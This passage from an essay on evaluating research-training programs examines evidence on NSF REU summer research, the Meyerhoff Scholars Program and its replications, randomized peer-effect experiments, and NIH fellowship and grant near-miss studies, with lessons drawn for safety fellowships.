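Former participants told researchers that the experience let them test whether they were suited to science. In interviews cited by the National Academies, students said that other kinds of mentored internship had also helped them, but only research had helped them decide whether to pursue a PhD. Some will decide against a PhD, which would be a failure by most of these studies' measures.

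Suppose that without a summer program, 50 of 100 students would start a PhD and 25 would finish, while with it, 40 would start and 28 would finish. Enrollment would be 10 percentage points lower with the program, but three more students would earn doctorates and 13 fewer would leave partway through.

Ten weeks of summer research with a neglectful mentor or a dull project might put off a student who would have loved a different laboratory. A program might also keep students in science who would be better off leaving. An earlier study of the RISE students, cited by the National Academies, found that the program didn't increase their interest in science careers but seemed to stop it from fading. That is valuable for students who would have made good scientists, but not for those who were losing interest because the work didn't suit them. Completed doctorates are a better measure than plans or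 enrollment, but they don't show whether the people who left went on to something better.

### Funding in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, many REU sites due for renewal learned that NSF had no money for their summer programs. Researchers on social media counted 52 new REU grants that year, compared with around 200 each year since 2015, according to Zhang's report in May. NSF also terminated 15 active site grants in April.

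Congress rejected the deep cuts to science that the White House had proposed for 2026, but grants were still slow to arrive. By May 2026 NSF had made fewer than half as many awards as a year earlier, according to the Daily Bruin (2026). That count covers all of NSF, so it doesn't show how many REU sites got money. For 2027 the administration has requested a 55% cut, which would leave enough for about 2,100 NSF grants, down from 5,800 in 2025, according to AERA's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request Proposes Deep Cuts to Education Research*.

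REU itself has survived, and NSF is accepting proposals until August 2027, according to its listing *Research Experiences for Undergraduates (REU)*, updated in August 2026. NSF's estimate of 1,350 awards worth $84.8 million may be out of date, since it first posted the notice in 2023. The Computing Research Association was due to start using NSF money to fund supplements in some computing fields in April 2026, according to CPS-VO's *Computing Research Association (CRA) to fund REU Supplements Starting April 15, 2026*.

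The cancellations may have created a better comparison group than any in the REU study. Portland State had already accepted its students for 2025 when it lost its grant. Those students had been through a similar selection process to students at sites that went ahead, and they lost their places for reasons unrelated to their ability. If the 15 terminated sites had each accepted eight to ten students, researchers could compare about 135 people with the many students whose programs ran, with a margin of error of around 9 percentage points. NSF did not choose the 15 sites at random, so researchers would need to compare the terminated sites with similar ones that ran.

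## The Meyerhoff Scholars Program and the effect of peers

The Meyerhoff Scholars Program at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) compares its students with people who turned down a place, unlike Portland State's students, who had won a place in a research program and then lost it. Meyerhoff lasts four years rather than ten weeks, and the people who run programs like it think they work partly because students go through them as a close group. Fellowships often say the same of their cohorts. Researchers elsewhere have tested peer influence by assigning people's companions at random.

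### Four years in a cohort

UMBC set up the program in 1988 to help more African-American men become scientists. It soon also admitted women, and in 1996 it opened to students of any background who wanted to make science more diverse. *Replicating Meyerhoff for Inclusive Excellence in STEM* (Sto. Domingo, Sharp and colleagues, 2019) reports that 1,490 students had enrolled by the summer of 2018, about 71% of them from underrepresented minorities. Staff choose students based on grades, test scores, research experience, interest in a research career, and interviews.

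Students arrive before their first year for Summer Bridge, six weeks of intensive mathematics and science. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, each cohort has 20 to 60 students, who live together as freshmen. They study in groups, see advisers and counselors often, and get help finding laboratory work and summer internships. They also receive a four-year scholarship, which covered full tuition and housing for early cohorts but now depends on academic merit for its amount.

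The program has the narrow goal of getting its students to earn a PhD, or a combined MD-PhD, in a STEM subject. A student who would rather be a family doctor or a software engineer has good reason to go elsewhere.

### Students who turned it down

*Outcomes and Processes in the Meyerhoff Scholars Program* (Maton and colleagues, 2016) covers African-American students who were offered places in the program for 1989 to 2004. Of these, 533 joined, and 260 declined and went to another university. The table shows how many had earned a STEM PhD.

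| Year of entry | Joined | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–1996 | 57 of 260 (21.9%) | 6 of 108 (5.6%) |
| 1997–2004 | 80 of 219 (36.5%) | 9 of 141 (6.4%) |
| All years | 137 of 479 (28.6%) | 15 of 249 (6.0%) |

Scholars were 4.8 times as likely as decliners to earn a STEM PhD, a gap of about 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 18 to 28). The table leaves out 29 scholars who were still working on a doctorate and 36 people whose outcome the researchers couldn't establish. These omissions can't explain the gap, because even if none of the missing scholars ever finished and every missing decliner had a PhD, the rates would be 26% for scholars and 10% for decliners.

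After adjusting for test scores, high-school grades, gender and year of entry, Maton and colleagues report an odds ratio of 7.5. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so an odds ratio above 1 exaggerates how many times more likely the outcome is. Starting from 6%, an odds ratio of 7.5 gives about 32%, a bit more than five times as high. The paper nevertheless describes the result as "7.5 times more likely", and UMBC has repeated that number on its website.

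The comparison addresses one problem with the studies of undergraduate research, because the same staff had chosen everyone in it from their applications and interviews. What the staff saw therefore can't explain the gap unless it also affected who accepted. The students who declined even had slightly better test scores and grades. Maton and colleagues describe the differences in mathematics scores and grades as insignificant, but their published averages and standard deviations imply that neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

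Maton and colleagues acknowledge that the students who chose to join may have been more committed from the start. They point out that everyone who got an offer had expressed a strong interest in a STEM PhD and began college in a STEM subject. But anyone applying for a scholarship meant for future researchers has a reason to say they want to become one.

Commitment to research could explain part of the gap. Suppose that, without the program, 15% of students who are set on research would earn a PhD and 2% of the others would. The 15% is the PhD rate that the 20-year study found in MARC's comparison group, whose members were also keen on research. If about a third of the decliners were set on research, about 6% of decliners would earn PhDs, which matches the actual rate. If all the scholars were set on research, 15% of them would have earned PhDs without the program, so the program added 14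 percentage points rather than 23. Commitment could explain the whole gap only if 29% of committed students would earn PhDs without the program, which seems too high. So the program probably had a large effect, though perhaps not much more than half the raw gap.

The decliners also attended other universities, so the comparison is between being in the program at UMBC and attending whatever university each decliner chose. For some, that was presumably a more famous one with tougher competition in first-year chemistry. In earlier studies by the same group, scholars were about twice as likely as decliners to complete a STEM bachelor's degree. If so, among those who completed one, scholars were only about 2.4 times as likely as decliners to go on to a PhD, and much of the program's apparent advantage comes from keeping undergraduates in science.

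The scholars' PhD rate rose from 22% to 37% between the earlier and later cohorts, while the rate among those who declined the program barely changed. Maton and colleagues mention both a better program and more PhD-focused students as possible reasons. The share of people in the table who had declined also rose, from 29% to 39%. If students with doubts about research were increasingly going elsewhere, the scholars' rate would have risen even if the program had stayed the same.

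They also worry that random assignment would now be unethical, because it would deny worthy students a program that seems to work. That objection is weak for any program that has to turn away suitable applicants anyway. UMBC's method is hard to copy in practice because it needs many people who were offered a place and declined. UMBC had 260 because, over 16 years, a third of the people it made offers to turned them down.

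### Two copies

In 2013 Pennsylvania State University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) started their own versions, the Millennium Scholars Program and the Chancellor's Science Scholars Program, with support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. They copied or closely adapted every major component, including the selection interviews. Their staff trained at UMBC for several weeks and took part in its student selection and Summer Bridge, then spoke with UMBC's staff by video every two weeks. The main differences were in funding and local rules. Penn State's *New research shows promise for success of underrepresented scholars in STEM* reports that Penn State scholars received full tuition, while UNC paid only part of the cost.

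Penn State and UNC copied the Meyerhoff program, and 50% of Penn State's first cohort and 21% of UNC's went straight into PhD or MD-PhD programs after four years. The figure for Meyerhoff's own first cohort was 10%, and it is now about 48%. Sto. Domingo and colleagues conclude that the copies immediately matched or exceeded the original. However, UNC started with around 20 students, so its 21% is about four people, and the difference from Meyerhoff's first cohort could easily be chance.

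Meyerhoff's first cohort is also an odd baseline for Penn State's program. It enrolled in 1989 at UMBC, where only one African-American graduate had ever gone on to a STEM PhD. Penn State was already among the top five American universities for producing future STEM PhDs, and its staff could draw on 24 years of UMBC's experience. Beating the 1989 figure shows that a new program can avoid a slow start, but not how many of Penn State's students would have started a PhD without the program.

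Sto. Domingo and colleagues compared program students on all three campuses with others at the same university who had similar grades, test scores, academic interests, ethnicity and gender. Between 91% and 94% of program students stayed in STEM, compared with 78% to 80% of the matched students, and their average grades were about a third of a point higher. This comparison holds the university constant, unlike the one with decliners. But the matched students had not passed the interviews. The comparison also covers only staying in STEM and grades, and there is no similar one for PhDs, the outcome the programs exist to produce.

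There also seem to be no published figures on how many of the Penn State and UNC scholars have finished a doctorate, although some of the first cohort should have by now. *Designing for Change* (Perez, 2026) returns to the two programs, using 91 interviews from 2021 and 2022, but it examines how they could change their universities. Perez is responding to critics who think such programs teach students to cope with hostile departments without changing the departments. Their complaint is reasonable, and PhD counts can't show whether it is correct.

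UNC and Penn State each put about $0.5 million into their copies of the program in the first year, and by the fourth year they were putting in $2.0 million and $2.6 million a year. If each program had about 120 students by then, that is $17,000 to $22,000 per student per year, or roughly $67,000 to $87,000 for a four-year degree. Each extra PhD would cost about $300,000 to $380,000 if the programs raised the PhD rate by Meyerhoff's full 23 percentage points, or about $480,000 to $620,000 if they raised it by 14. Much of this is scholarship money that families or other funders would otherwise have had to find, so the cost to society is lower.

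Others have adopted the model anyway. UMBC began partnerships with UC Berkeley and UC San Diego in 2019, and its page *About the Meyerhoff Scholars Program* links to news of a $6.9 million Chan Zuckerberg investment in programs based on the model. In *Think 500, not 50! A scalable approach to student success in STEM*, UMBC researchers looked for an approach that could reach more students.

### Can any one part take the credit?

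Amy Freeman, who directed the Penn State program, told The Hechinger Report that "no one single element is enough". She may be right, but the replications can't test her claim because both universities copied every element. Money might explain why UNC, which paid less of its students' costs, sent fewer of them to PhD programs, but the two programs also differed in many other ways. For example, only 4% of UNC's scholars studied engineering, compared with 35% of Penn State's.

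It is hard to isolate the effect of research experience, which looks like the obvious reason Meyerhoff students enter PhD programs. Students who did more research, in summer or during the academic year, might be expected to enter PhD programs more often even if the research had no effect, because those already planning a PhD have the most reason to seek out a laboratory. Comparing students inside the program removes the difference between joining and declining, but students still choose how much research to do. The program could learn more by randomly choosing which students get an academic-year laboratory place first when there aren't enough for everybody.

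To find out whether group spirit matters, Maton and colleagues surveyed 109 students who entered the program between 2010 and 2013. They asked about students' sense of community after Summer Bridge, how useful they found the program a year later, and how strongly they identified as scientists at the end of their second year. Students who felt more community later found the program more useful (a correlation of 0.40) and identified more strongly as scientists (0.29). When the researchers controlled for perceived usefulness, the link between community and scientific identity fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. They think community helps students benefit from the program, which in turn makes them feel like scientists.

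A cheerful student who already thinks of herself as a scientist would score high on all three surveys, whatever the program did. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out, because they didn't measure scientific identity at entry. The US employment programs also showed that participants' ratings of a program's usefulness are a poor guide to its effect.

### Random neighbours and partners

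Friends resemble each other because people choose friends like themselves, and because they have the same teachers and similar money and luck. To learn whether peers change each other, a researcher has to decide who meets whom.

Hasan and Koning (2019), in *Prior ties and the limits of peer effects on startup team performance*, studied peer effects in a field experiment at a startup bootcamp. Teams that knew nobody else there built prototypes about two-thirds of a standard deviation better when their neighbours' performance was one standard deviation better. Teams with many existing ties at the bootcamp talked less to their neighbours, and their neighbours' performance made no difference to them. The researchers couldn't assign friendships at random, so the teams with ties may have differed in other ways. It is still plausible that the ties themselves reduced the neighbours' influence. This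 matters for safety fellowships that recruit heavily from a few university groups, because fellows who arrive with friends may spend the summer with them rather than with other fellows.

The partner mattered even more in an experiment in India. In *When Does Advice Impact Startup Performance?*, Chatterji, Delecourt and colleagues (2018) randomly paired 100 founders of growing software companies at a three-day retreat in January 2016. For about two days the partners advised each other on managing people and growing their companies. The researchers had already asked every founder how often they set goals, measured performance and gave feedback. Two years later, founders whose partner scored one standard deviation higher on an index of these answers, roughly the difference between doing these things monthly and weekly, had 28% more employees, and their companies were 10 percentage points more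 likely to have survived.

These are large effects for two days of conversation, and there were only 50 pairs. The two results also overlap, because the researchers counted closed companies as having no employees. The active managers tended to run larger companies and to come from better business schools and accelerators, so their partners may have benefited from something other than advice about feedback. Adjusting for the partner's training and company size didn't change the results, which makes that less likely. Founders who had an MBA or had been through an accelerator or incubator hardly responded to their partner, perhaps because they already had other sources of advice.

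Neither experiment shows that having peers is better than having none. Both compare people who got good peers with people who got worse ones, and in India the founders paired with passive managers were more likely to fail. Somebody has to get the passive managers. Suppose each person gains c times the average ability of the others in the group, and write x for a person's ability. If all groups are the same size, the total gain across everyone is:

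c × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

Rearranging the groups can raise the total benefit only if some people gain more than others from the same peer. Otherwise, moving a brilliant fellow to another office helps her new officemates exactly as much as it hurts her old ones. The Indian results hint that some people do gain more, and a program that acted on those results would pair its most active managers with founders who have no business training.

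Khandelwal and Singh (2025), in *Peer Effects in Social Networks*, tested whether training with a partner works better than training alone. They mapped who knew whom among 2,840 women in 31 Nepali villages, then offered some of the women three days of training in starting a business. Some attended alone, and others attended with a partner the researchers had assigned from their village. Training improved business knowledge, but attending with a partner added nothing on average. A year later, women who had trained alone were more likely than untrained women to have taken steps to open a business, while those who had trained in pairs were not. The difference between the two trained groups could be chance, so this doesn't prove that partners did harm, but it gives little support for pairing.

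Some partners seemed to help. Just after the training, women had higher aspirations if their partner was socially close to them and had more connections in the village. After a year, the partners who seemed to help were socially close but had fewer connections. Khandelwal and Singh suggest that popular women are good at motivating others and less popular ones are easier to work with. Their explanation rests on a pattern that reversed between two surveys, the second of which covered only part of the sample.

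The researchers also asked some pairs to share their contacts and discuss how those people could help them start a business. Each pair shared six or seven contacts on average, fewer if the two women belonged to different castes, and got no further benefit. A fellowship that circulates a spreadsheet of everyone's contacts might also see no benefit, although it is hard to make a useful introduction in a village where people mostly know each other's friends.

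Khandelwal and Singh also simulate other pairings and conclude that matching women by their position in the network could produce larger gains. Someone has tried a similar idea, and the result is worth knowing before acting on this conclusion.

### The squadrons that backfired

The US Air Force Academy assigns its freshmen to squadrons in groups of about 30, who live, eat and study together and see little of anyone else. For years it did so at random within demographic groups. Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013), in *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?*, used data from those years to estimate that the weakest third of students earned better grades when more of their squadron had high SAT verbal scores. Students in the middle third did not benefit. When gains differ between students in this way, rearranging the groups can be worthwhile.

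The academy's leaders wanted fewer students on academic probation, so they let the researchers redesign the squadrons for the students entering in 2007 and 2008. Half the students went into random squadrons, as before. A computer assigned the other half, placing weak students in squadrons with many high scorers. This raised the average share of high scorers among a weak student's peers from 28% to 38%. The other squadrons in this half consisted mostly of middling students.

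| Students, by predicted grades | Predicted effect (grade points) | Actual effect (grade points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | +0.053 | −0.061 |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 |
| Strongest third | +0.003 | −0.012 |

The weakest students, whom the scheme was supposed to help, did worse than similar students in randomly assigned squadrons. The harm was small on a four-point scale and may have been negligible, since its 95% interval runs from about −0.12 to almost exactly zero. But the interval clearly excludes the predicted gain. The middle third, for whom the researchers had expected almost no change, did better.

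Carrell and colleagues checked whether their original estimates had been a fluke. They got similar ones from the new random squadrons, so high scorers still seemed to help weak students there. But the designed squadrons had changed who spent time together. In a survey, weak students in the designed squadrons reported that the share of their study partners who were also weak was 17 percentage points higher than in the random squadrons. About 12 or 13 of those points arose because the design had put more weak students in the same squadron. The rest arose because students chose partners like themselves more often than random choice would predict. With few middling students between them, the strong and the weak had split into separate groups.

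Only about a quarter of students answered that survey, a year or more later, so the explanation is less certain than the grades. Carrell and colleagues also can't rule out that the middling students had themselves been helping the weak students, for example by explaining things in a way they could follow. Either way, an estimate from randomly mixed groups failed to predict what would happen in groups that random assignment had rarely produced.

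A fellowship can decide who gets in, who shares an office and who works on which project, but it can't decide who asks whom for help after hours, which may be where most of the benefit comes from. A similar design, such as filling each office with a few published researchers and a few complete beginners, might therefore not work. Requiring people to work together gives a fellowship more influence over who helps whom, as when the Indian retreat gave each founder one partner and two days of set tasks, but the benefit still depends on getting a good partner.

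The academy kept half its students in random groups, and any program could do the same. Without those groups, its leaders would have seen only the usual spread of grades and not known that the new squadrons were failing. A fellowship would lose nothing by assigning desks and project partners at random, since people are poor at predicting the best arrangement. After several cohorts, it could check whether fellows who sat near productive researchers did better work. It would still need a comparison with people outside the program to know whether the fellowship itself had helped.

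## Research fellowships and grants: winners against near misses

Agencies that award research fellowships and grants usually ask experts to score each application, fund roughly from the top down until the budget runs out, and keep the scores. They can also see which rejected applicants apply again. These records let researchers compare the careers of winners and near misses over many years.

Much of the data comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research. Most of the American studies examine one of two NIH awards. The F32 fellowship funds up to three years of research in a mentor's laboratory for people who have just finished a doctorate. The R01 grant funds a specific project, and winning one is a common sign that a scientist has become independent.

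### About one extra paper

*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) studied all applications for the two awards from 1980 to 2000. The NIH funded these mostly in order of review score. The paper compared winners with losers, first by adjusting for score, earlier publications and other traits, and then with a fuzzy regression discontinuity at the funding line.

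Both methods suggest that either award leads to about one more publication over the next five years. Jacob and Lefgren put the gain at about 20% for fellows and 7% for R01 winners, who publish much more to begin with. Their underlying figures, however, work out to 15% for the fellowship, which raised the average from 4.6 papers to about 5.3, and 8% for the grant, which added 1.18 papers to a base of 14.

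The fellowship also raised the chance of publishing anything by 11%, and of publishing at least five papers by 23%, so it may have kept some people in research who would otherwise have left.

The average R01 in the sample was worth $1.7 million. Dividing that by 1.18 extra papers gives about $1.4 million per extra paper. This isn't what a paper costs, and it's a poor measure of whether the grants were a good use of money, because rejected applicants mostly carried on with their research.

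### When losers find other money

Suppose a scientist would publish 15 papers in five years with a grant and 9 without one. If the applicants whom the NIH rejects never found other money, winners would publish 6 more papers than losers. If five in six of them find an equally good grant elsewhere, the losers average 14 papers and the gap is only 1. Write m for the number of papers that the money adds and s for the share of losers who replace it:

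observed gap = (1 − s) × m

A scientist can use the gap of one paper to judge how much she would lose from a rejection, but it is the wrong figure for a government deciding how much research to fund.

Jacob and Lefgren found some evidence that rejected R01 applicants replaced the money with other funding. Their papers were less likely than winners' papers to credit the NIH, but just as likely to credit at least one funder. Papers listed 2.45 funding sources on average, with no statistically significant difference between the two groups. This is a rough check, because it counts a small travel grant the same as a million-dollar one. It also misses projects that scientists abandoned for lack of money, since those produced no papers.

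If other funders have fixed budgets, a scientist who loses an NIH grant and wins a foundation grant instead has taken it from another scientist. In the example, the displaced scientist publishes 9 papers instead of 15. One more NIH grant would have left both scientists funded and added 6 papers, all by the displaced scientist. Displacement usually makes a program look better than it is, but here it makes the NIH look worse. A near-miss test of a safety fellowship would have the same problem if many rejected applicants went to a similar program.

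The fellowship may have had a larger proportional effect than the grant because new PhDs have fewer alternatives. The F32 is often a fellow's main or only source of funding, while an established scientist may have several grants and well-funded co-authors.

### Later awards for former fellows

*The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) estimated that an F32 fellowship raised the chance of later winning an NIH research grant by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and the chance of winning an R01 by 4.6 to 6.1 points. The study used matched comparisons of people who applied between 1996 and 2008, followed them until 2015, and counted grants received at least four years after they applied.

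The journal version, *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2023), gives lower estimates of 4.0 to 6.3 points for any research grant and 2.6 to 4.6 for an R01. Heggeness and colleagues last revised the working paper on June 20, 2026, but its abstract still gives the higher range.

The size of the effect depends heavily on who is compared with whom. The table combines results from the two versions.

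| Comparison of fellows with rejected applicants | Gap in chance of a later NIH research grant |
|---|---|
| All 27,580 applicants, no adjustment | 13.0 points |
| 14,276 better-ranked applicants, no adjustment | 10.1 points |
| Matched on recorded traits, but not on review score | 8.2 points |
| Matched on recorded traits and review score | 6.3 points |
| Matched on review score only | 4.0 points |
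| Matched on review score only, after balancing the groups by institute and year | 1.5 points |

The 8.2-point estimate is probably too high because it does not adjust for the best available measure of application quality. Oddly, matching on the score and many other traits gives a larger effect than matching on the score alone, perhaps because matching on many traits at once can pair people whose scores are further apart. The 1.5-point estimate is not statistically significant, and the published range excludes it, although three other estimates from the same balanced groups run from 3.9 to 6.3 points. An effect of around 4 points seems more believable than one of 8.

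Two years of the fellowship cost about $120,000. If it raises the chance of later winning a research grant by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points, the NIH spends between $1.9 million and $3 million for each additional grant winner. The cost to society is lower, because many rejected applicants become postdocs anyway, paid from a mentor's grant.

When a fellowship helps someone win an NIH grant, that person may also displace another scientist, because the NIH's budget doesn't grow when more former fellows apply. Similarly, when funders' budgets are fixed, a safety fellowship that counts its alumni's grants may be counting some that other researchers would otherwise have won.

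### When staff depart from the ranking

Heggeness and colleagues used matching because they believe cutoff designs don't work for this fellowship, as Ginther and Heggeness had also argued in a 2020 paper. After reviewers score the applications, staff at each NIH institute read them, weigh them against the institute's priorities and recommend a list. The director or a delegate then decides. According to Heggeness and colleagues, decisions on about 12.3% of applications didn't follow the score order, with the share ranging from 6.9% to 20.9% in individual funding rounds.

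When staff choose applicants out of rank order, they create a serious problem for an evaluator who infers the cutoff from who was funded. Suppose ten people apply for four places, and staff choose those ranked 1, 2, 4 and 7. If the evaluator draws the line just below the last person funded, she will compare number 7, whom staff chose over higher-ranked applicants, with number 8. If staff were good at spotting promise, she will mistake the results of their judgment for an effect of the fellowship.

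She could instead draw the line after number 4, because there were four places. If staff fixed that number before seeing the ranking, they couldn't move anyone across the line. Three of the top four applicants and one of the next four got a place, so crossing the line raised the chance of getting one by 50 percentage points. With enough rounds like this, a fuzzy regression discontinuity can still work. As at Start-Up Chile, discretion makes the estimate less precise but doesn't by itself bias it.

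Heggeness and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they reject fuzzy designs as well as sharp ones. Their criticism of how Jacob and Lefgren analyzed the fellowship is stronger. The NIH makes its decisions in three rounds a year, each with its own funding cutoff, but Heggeness and colleagues say that Jacob and Lefgren grouped applications only by year and institute.

Staff discretion is at least as big a problem for matching. When two people with the same score apply to the same institute in the same round and only one gets a fellowship, it is usually because staff preferred that person. Staff read the full application and a summary of the reviewers' comments, and Heggeness and colleagues matched on neither. This weakens their argument that discretion does little harm because staff couldn't see whatever the data leave out. Pairs from different rounds give a fairer comparison, since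 one person may have missed out only because the cutoff was higher in that round.

*Negotiating science funding* (Medeuov, Rodionova and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,488 applications to a 2017 competition in Kazakhstan, where anonymous experts scored the proposals and panels of local science managers then chose the winners. The scores explained little of who won, and organizational closeness to the decision-makers mattered most. Comparing applicants just above and below a score cutoff would be nearly useless for measuring the effect of funding there, because crossing the cutoff would barely change anyone's chance of getting it. Comparing winners and losers with similar scores would also mislead, since applicants with good connections would probably do well in the next competition whether or not they won this one.

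### Early winners get more later

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists who are already well known get more than their share of credit for new work. He called this the Matthew effect, after the promise in the Gospel of Matthew that those who have will be given more. The same may happen with grants. If winning one makes it easier to win the next, two equally good scientists on either side of a funding cutoff could end up with very different careers.

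A 2018 study by Bol and colleagues compared applicants in the Netherlands who fell just above and just below the funding line. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, those just above it went on to accumulate more than twice as much funding. Winners had more resources to spend on new applications, while losers stopped competing.

More money doesn't necessarily lead to more or better research. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that winners of early-career grants in the UK brought in more research income afterwards, but that their academic output was no different overall. However, women who won improved their citations and influence more than women who didn't win. This could be because recognition helps people whose work gets too little credit, but the finding comes from a subgroup and needs to be replicated.

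### Do near misses do better work?

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares 561 narrow winners of NIH R01 grants with 623 near misses, all of whose applications scored very close to the funding line. These scientists applied between 1990 and 2005, within three years of their first NIH application. The two groups had similar records beforehand, but the winners received grants averaging $1.3 million over five years.

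Wang and colleagues estimate that narrowly missing an NIH grant made applicants 12.6 percentage points more likely to disappear from the NIH's records over ten years, neither applying for nor holding a grant again. The near misses who remained published about as many papers as the remaining winners, but 16.1% of their papers in the first five years were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

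Losing $1.3 million would be a surprising way to improve someone's research, so Wang and colleagues looked for other explanations. Near misses had not moved to better collaborators, changed institutions or switched topics in ways that could explain the gap, and they did not seem to have made up the money elsewhere. Wang and colleagues suggest that failure may have taught the near misses something or made them try harder.

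The evidence is weaker than some of its tiny p-values suggest, because those come from tests that treat each paper as a separate observation, even though one scientist may have written dozens. The main results have p-values of 0.041 and 0.046 in the regression discontinuity estimates, which try to rule out hidden differences between people.

The finding also describes only the people who stayed. Near misses who stayed had, on average, about 1.21 times as many highly cited papers as winners who stayed. Suppose 80% of the winners and 68% of the near misses were still active, and that people who left published nothing more. The share of near misses still active would then be 0.85 times the share of winners. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.03, so counting everyone who started, the two groups would have produced almost the same number of highly cited papers per person.

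### Testing both claims on the same data

The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how science is funded and organized, has tested both claims together in a study led by Vincent Traag of Leiden University. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* summarizes the results. The team used 109,624 applications to 14 programs run by six funders, three in Canada and one each in Austria, Luxembourg and the UK.

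Of the early-career applicants who won funding, 26% later won one of the same funder's grants for more senior researchers, compared with 15% of those who lost. Among applicants near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, a gap of nearly 3 points before rounding. Most of the original 11-point gap therefore seems to reflect existing differences between winners and losers.

Even the small gap near the cutoff is uncertain. The team reports a p-value of 0.087, which here means an 8.7% probability that the true difference is not positive. The comparison covers 1,699 people, and if about half of them were winners, the 95% interval would run from roughly −1 to 6 points.

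Most of these programs had no strict cutoff, so the team estimated one from the scores and decisions. It then took the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to each estimated cutoff. Staff or panels may have picked the funded ones for reasons the scores don't capture, which is the problem Heggeness and colleagues warned about. However, the funded and unfunded applicants were similar in age, time since their PhD, earlier publications and citations.

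RoRI reports that the Matthew effect appeared across all the funders and countries, but its detailed results are mixed. At Luxembourg's national fund, 46% of narrow winners and 14% of near misses won later funding. At Canada's health research agency, near misses did better than narrow winners (50% against 38%). Among all applicants to the Austrian fund, early losers did better than early winners. Most of the differences near individual funders' funding lines could easily be due to chance.

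To study applicants further from the funding cutoff, Traag's team built a statistical model that estimates each applicant's underlying quality from review scores and citations. For an applicant of average estimated quality, the chance of applying again within five years was 36% after winning and 29% after losing. When earlier winners applied again, their review scores were no better and may have been slightly worse.

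The winners' advantage therefore seems to come mainly from applying more often, not from reviewers favouring them. If 18% of near misses later win funding, raising their application rate from 29% to 36% would increase that share to about 22%, assuming the extra applicants were as likely to succeed as the others. This increase is more than enough to explain the gap between winners and near misses close to the funding cutoff.

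### Who comes back after losing

The setback finding appears in the new data too. Traag's team measured how often other researchers cited each person's papers, relative to the average for the same field and year. Among people near the funding cutoff who applied again five years later, the papers that near misses published in between scored 6.35 on average, compared with 3.90 for the winners' papers.

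But this comparison leaves out everyone who didn't apply again. Among all applicants near the funding cutoff, the papers that winners and losers published after the first decision had similar citation rates. If losing made people better scientists, some of the improvement should have shown up in those rates. More likely, losers tend to reapply only when their research is going well, while winners reapply more or less regardless.

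An invented example shows how this can create a gap even when losing has no effect on anyone's work. Suppose there are 100 narrow winners and 100 near misses, and each group has 50 strong researchers and 50 ordinary ones. Of the strong researchers' papers, 20% are highly cited, compared with 10% of the ordinary researchers' papers. Everyone publishes the same number of papers.

| Group (invented) | Strong | Ordinary | Highly cited papers |
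|---|---|---|---|
| All winners | 50 | 50 | 15% |
| All near misses | 50 | 50 | 15% |
| Winners who apply again | 40 | 40 | 15% |
| Near misses who apply again | 50 | 10 | 18.3% |
| Winners who apply again, without the 20 weakest | 40 | 20 | 16.7% |

The near misses who return look 3.3 percentage points better than the winners who return, but only because so many ordinary researchers among the near misses gave up. Statisticians call this collider bias. It arises when a study includes only people who passed a filter, and both the treatment and something related to the outcome affected who passed. The trial by Bailey and colleagues would have had the same flaw if it had compared only the startups that survived training.

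Wang and colleagues tried to deal with this problem by removing winners with many papers but few highly cited ones until the same share of each group remained. The near misses still did better. That isn't conclusive, because removing weak winners doesn't bring back the ten strong ones who had already left. In the last row of the table, a gap of 1.7 points remains even though losing had no effect.

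They also found that the near misses and winners who stayed had similar records before they applied. But whether a near miss stayed may have depended on what happened after the rejection. A scientist whose experiment succeeds in the year after a rejection has a good reason to try again, and her earlier record would not have predicted that success.

The replication doesn't disprove the NIH finding, because it used other funders and average citations, whereas Wang and colleagues used NIH data and mostly looked at highly cited papers. Wang's team also found the same pattern when they defined staying as continuing to publish. However, at individual funders in the replication, the gap was statistically significant only in Austria, and it disappeared everywhere when the team looked at people who applied again after ten years instead of five. So a rejected applicant has little reason to think that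 rejection itself will improve her work.

### Applicants who stop applying

The NIH fellowship data also suggest that fellows won more later grants mainly because more of them applied. In the better-ranked group studied by Heggeness and colleagues, 42% of fellows later applied for a research grant, compared with 29% of those who had missed out on the fellowship. Among those who applied, about 63% of the fellows and 57% of the others won at least one grant. If the rejected group had applied as often as the fellows but kept its own success rate, about three-quarters of the gap in later grants would have disappeared. These figures aren't adjusted for differences between the groups, but they fit what Traag's team found.

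Nobody knows exactly why rejected applicants apply less. Some probably lose confidence, and others leave research because they have no salary. The RoRI team could follow applicants only within one funder, so it can't distinguish these people from those who apply to another funder or move abroad. That limit may also make the Matthew effect look bigger than it is.

Traag recommends that funders tell near misses how close they came and encourage them to apply again. RoRI notes that funders often say only whether a proposal succeeded. A letter telling applicants they came close costs almost nothing and could keep them from taking the decision as a judgment on their ability. Canada's health research agency goes further by offering bridge grants to highly ranked applicants who miss out, which may be one reason its near misses do well.

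Studies comparing winners with losers show that losers apply less often afterwards, but not that a kinder, more detailed rejection letter would lead more of them to apply again. A funder could test this by sending such a letter to a randomly chosen half of its near misses and comparing how many in each half reapply. A safety fellowship could run the same test with its rejection emails.

Getting more people to reapply isn't always a benefit. When a funder's budget is fixed, more applications mean more rejections and more time spent writing proposals. Stopping is also a good decision for some applicants. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that PhDs who leave science disproportionately work for large employers that pay well. Encouragement is most useful for people who would do excellent research and have misread a near miss as a clear failure.

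### The strongest applicants

Like other cutoff designs, near-miss studies can't show how the strongest applicants would have done without funding, because funders reject very few of them.

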